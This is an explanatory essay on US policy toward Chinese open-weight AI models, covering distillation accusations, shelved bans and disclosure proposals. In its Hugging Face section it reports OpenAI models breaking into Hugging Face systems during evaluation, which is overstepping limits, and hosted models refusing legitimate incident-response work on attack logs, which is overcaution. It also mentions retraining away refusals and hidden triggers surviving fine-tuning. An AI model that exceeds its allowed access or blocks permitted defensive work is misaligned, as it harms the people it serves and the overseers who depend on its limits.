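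The better-known complaint is that DeepSeek built R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI's submission does not mention this, but the accusation was already public. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said in January that OpenAI had evidence of it. If DeepSeek did this, the harm happened during training, and where people run R1 now does not change it. A ban would punish DeepSeek and might deter others, but it would not protect a US firm that uses R1.

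The agencies made the accusation official in their September 2026 advisory. It describes an organised campaign by DeepSeek, since at least late 2024, to collect outputs from American models and use them to train V3 and R1, which is built on V3. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data. Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the figure had persuaded markets that a leading model could be cheap to build.

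The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). DeepSeek updated both models later, which could explain some of the newer names on the list, but not GPT-5, which came out after the period the agencies give. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which DeepSeek could have used for the original R1. The central accusation may well be true, but the advisory is not careful enough to settle it.

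*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a July 2026 meeting at which American officials warned that some distillation could amount to IP theft. Chinese officials replied that it was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice was widespread and often public. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

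Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers do it too, as Hugging Face did to make OlympicCoder. The difference is that DeepSeek's terms allow it, while OpenAI's restrict using its outputs to build competing models. The agencies also describe Chinese companies using networks of resellers to get around American companies' regional blocks, which is harder to defend as normal research.

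OpenAI's position is awkward because, in the same submission, it asked for the freedom to train on copyrighted work without permission. It argued that such training creates something "wholly new and different" and doesn't reduce the value of the originals, whereas a distilled model competes directly with the one it learned from. Many writers and artists would say that ChatGPT also competes directly with the work it learned from.

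Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

### The charge of protectionism

The Internet Governance Project called OpenAI's proposals "neo-mercantilist", meaning they use state power to win markets for national companies. It pointed out that OpenAI had included a free market with fair competition in its definition of democratic AI, and then asked the government to keep a competitor out.

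In OpenAI's defence, it also wanted to promote American open models, some of which compete with its own products. Government tests by CAISI have since confirmed that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. CAISI is not neutral, since the commerce secretary used its 2025 results to declare that "American AI dominates", but it also publishes results that favour Chinese companies. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

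The security concerns are real, but a ban on weights in allied data centres is a poor way to address them. Restricting DeepSeek's app would address the risk to user data, and keeping its models out of critical infrastructure would address the most dangerous kind of manipulation. The broader ban would add little protection against crime or past distillation, but it would remove a cheap competitor from the places where businesses rent models.

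OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest in a proposal unrelated to China. The company suggested a faster route to federal security approval for AI suppliers, with criteria that could include being incorporated in the United States and having a "first-party" model among the top 20 on a recognised test. An American company that hosted someone else's open model, even an American model, would not meet the second criterion.

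## US policy on Chinese open models and the two companies' positions since 2025

### What the Action Plan took up

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July, included something each company had asked for. The plan has a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" and says America needs "leading open models founded on American values". It also says such models have "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research, as FedScoop (2025) reported.

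Hugging Face had asked the government to support open models, and OpenAI had also argued for spreading American ones abroad. The AI Action Plan's reasoning is closer to OpenAI's. Officials valued open models partly as a way to get other countries to standardise on American technology, whereas Hugging Face had praised openness without mentioning any foreign rival.

Under the plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is also to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations where appropriate. OpenAI had asked for tests of foreign models. Other respondents had made requests similar to those of OpenAI and Hugging Face, so the resemblance doesn't show that either company caused these provisions.

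OpenAI had proposed using the AI diffusion rule to keep some Chinese models out of allied data centres, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025. The administration has since worked on a narrower replacement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. The replacement concerns Chinese companies' remote use of chips, not other people's use of Chinese models.

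### Four restrictions that officials shelved

Parts of the government tried other routes. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July 2026, lists four that officials had considered the year before:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would in practice have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
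- The White House considered an executive order under which companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Axios' unnamed sources said that officials who feared stifling innovation had killed all four. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Axios.

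The executive order would probably have worked much like a ban. Suppose the law firm in Ohio rents R1 from Amazon. Amazon can't guarantee that the weights contain no back door, so it would most likely have stopped offering R1 rather than accept open-ended liability for a model it gets for free.

The Entity List is a less obvious way to restrict American access, because it mainly controls what Americans send to a foreign company, and a firm that downloads R1 sends DeepSeek nothing. Axios' source still expected a listing to effectively cut off American access. Cautious lawyers may advise their companies to avoid anything made by a listed firm.

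This option also seems to have got further than Axios' account suggests. In 2025, an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off for fear of escalating tensions, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Restricting DeepSeek may therefore need only a political decision.

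### Kimi K3 and the return of the ban

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and was roughly 40% cheaper. K3 was well behind American models at cyberattacks, but it gave American companies a cheaper alternative for much of their ordinary work.

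Talk of a ban resumed within days. Some advisers who had resisted one, including Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House, and officials worried about national security had become more vocal. But people familiar with the discussions told Axios to expect a slower approach than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

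According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, debated stronger measures with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After Silicon Valley objected, the administration backed off for the time being.

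A cloud ban of that kind might not have removed R1 from American servers. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone run the model, so Amazon can host it without doing business with DeepSeek. To remove it, the government would have to restrict the weights themselves, wherever a cloud company got them.

By 24 July officials had found a different basis for action. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft.

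The administration's new distinction is quite different from OpenAI's 2025 argument, which objected to DeepSeek because the Chinese state could compel it. Under the new distinction, a Chinese company that trained its model honestly would face no objection, however much power Beijing had over it. The government would have to show how a company trained its model, though, and whether distillation counts as theft is unsettled. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that legal experts regard distillation as a grey area.

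### OpenAI stops short of taking a side

The most controversial comment from OpenAI's side came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan. In June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team there working on policy for advanced AI. A month later, in a long X post about K3, Ball wrote that he was surprised the Chinese state still let companies release models this good. He also thought open models could deter investment in AI.

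In the passage that caused the controversy, quoted by Business Insider, Ball guessed that the administration would at some point "realize that their best strategy" was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk around the use of open-weight Chinese models". David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Ball replied that he had not been proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

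The wording only partly supports him. "I would guess" introduces a prediction, but people can only realise something that is true, so the sentence also reads as agreement that this would be the best strategy. Perhaps he meant the best strategy given the administration's aims. The prediction has held up fairly well, since by November officials were discussing a way to discourage Chinese models without restricting them.

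OpenAI's official statements were milder. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a spokesperson said, "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness." The headline goes further than anything OpenAI says in the article. The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks, but OpenAI had not explained how the framework would apply to open models.

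Asked about a ban on Chinese models, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", but he would not say outright that he opposed a ban. He said that "for any model, it's not really about who creates it", and that a model's safety, its uses and how to evaluate it were more important. In March 2025, however, R1's creator had been central to OpenAI's complaint about the model.

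OpenAI may have changed its position because it had by then seen how federal control over models could affect its own business. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why OpenAI avoided endorsing a measure that could have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

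A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies proposed banning open models. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Both statements could be true, because the source did not name OpenAI and Brockman was speaking about himself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

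In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems during what OpenAI (2026) called a "security incident during model evaluation".

The clean-up gave Hugging Face a new argument for open models. Its staff wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

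The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. Using AI agents, they finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the passwords and keys mentioned in the log inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, but Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the security team had tried one from a leading American company.

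Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that attackers ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Fortune. This is also a reason to use Hugging Face, but the incident supports his argument more than a hypothetical case would.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an attack. This is a stronger argument for open-weight models than for Chinese ones, because an American model could also fill that role. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Reflection AI all publish open-weight models. Some of these models might also refuse to read attack logs, but a security team can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing if it does so before an attack.

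GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model available at the time of the attack, when Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights. Axios described powerful American alternatives as "limited at best". Hugging Face's account doesn't mention trying an American open-weight model, so nobody knows whether one would have been good enough for this job. A somewhat weaker model might well have managed, because reading a log is easier than carrying out an attack.

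OpenAI also has a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This could deal with the refusals, but defenders would still have to send the log, and any passwords in it, to a hosted service. That would have been especially awkward here because OpenAI's own models were behind the attack.

An American ban would therefore deprive defenders of whatever advantage the best Chinese open model has over the best American one. It would barely affect criminals, who could keep using weights they had already downloaded or get them from a server abroad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. If he is right, that is a reason for developers not to publish dangerous weights, but a much weaker reason to stop American defenders from using weights that everyone else already has.

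### A letter that both companies signed

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed it over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

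The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and tools. Both requests are similar to ones Hugging Face made in March 2025. The signatories also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter did not mention China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used it to argue against a possible ban on Chinese models, and most of the press read it that way. But a company could sign it and still support restrictions on Moonshot, on the grounds that they would concern security, not openness. An interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations points out that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models as such, and that the argument was about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open.

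In practice, open models and Chinese models are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A ban aimed only at China would remove many of the models the signatories praised.

The letter's signatories also defended distillation, which is more surprising from OpenAI because it had warned against the practice. They called distillation a "widely used technique" and distinguished it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they wanted addressed through targeted legal and commercial measures. OpenAI could accept this distinction without giving up its complaint against DeepSeek. The signatories did not say how to tell the two apart, which is what Washington and the Chinese developers disagree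 about.

Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and safety tests for both open and closed models. Whether a company signed therefore doesn't reliably show its view of Chinese models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide".

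### What Washington is considering now

In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. Its text, which the White House did not plan to publish, states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models and that restrictions on their use were "still being negotiated separately".

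As of November, American officials had neither restricted nor punished any Chinese AI company, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A federal website had used one of Alibaba's models to help people search proposed regulations.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Senator Tom Cotton has urged the Commerce Department to ban Chinese models for government agencies and their contractors, Semafor reports. Cotton argued that audits offer only limited assurance against back doors. Such a ban could reach far if contractors had to avoid Chinese models in all their work, rather than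 only in their work for the government.

The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is intended to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed American models. Cotton's proposal instead addresses who uses the resulting models.

The mildest idea is to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it. Officials hope to discourage the use of these models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed it and said some risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines.

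Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The company told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models, and that the few Chinese ones it uses are open and run only through American providers. If a notice said only that Airbnb "uses Chinese AI", customers would probably worry that their messages go to China, though by Airbnb's account they don't.

Derivative models would be even harder to handle. Suppose a start-up in Texas trains Qwen further on American contracts and sells the result to the law firm in Ohio as a document-review tool. If the rule covered only models as Chinese companies released them, the start-up would have nothing to disclose, and anyone could avoid the rule with a little extra training. If it covered every model descended from Chinese weights, the start-up would have to disclose, and so might the law firm, which may not know which model its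 supplier started from.

Officials could take a middle position and exempt models that have changed enough, but they would need a way to measure the change. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. An outsider cannot tell from either description how much of the original model's behaviour remains, and further training does not reliably remove a political bias or a hidden trigger.

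Now suppose the start-up trains Meta's Llama on answers written by Qwen. Llama could pick up some of Qwen's bias from those answers, but a rule based on weights would not cover the product because it contains no Chinese weights. A rule that also covered training on outputs would apply to this product and any other American model whose developers had used Chinese models to write training data. Many of those developers may not have recorded where each answer came from.
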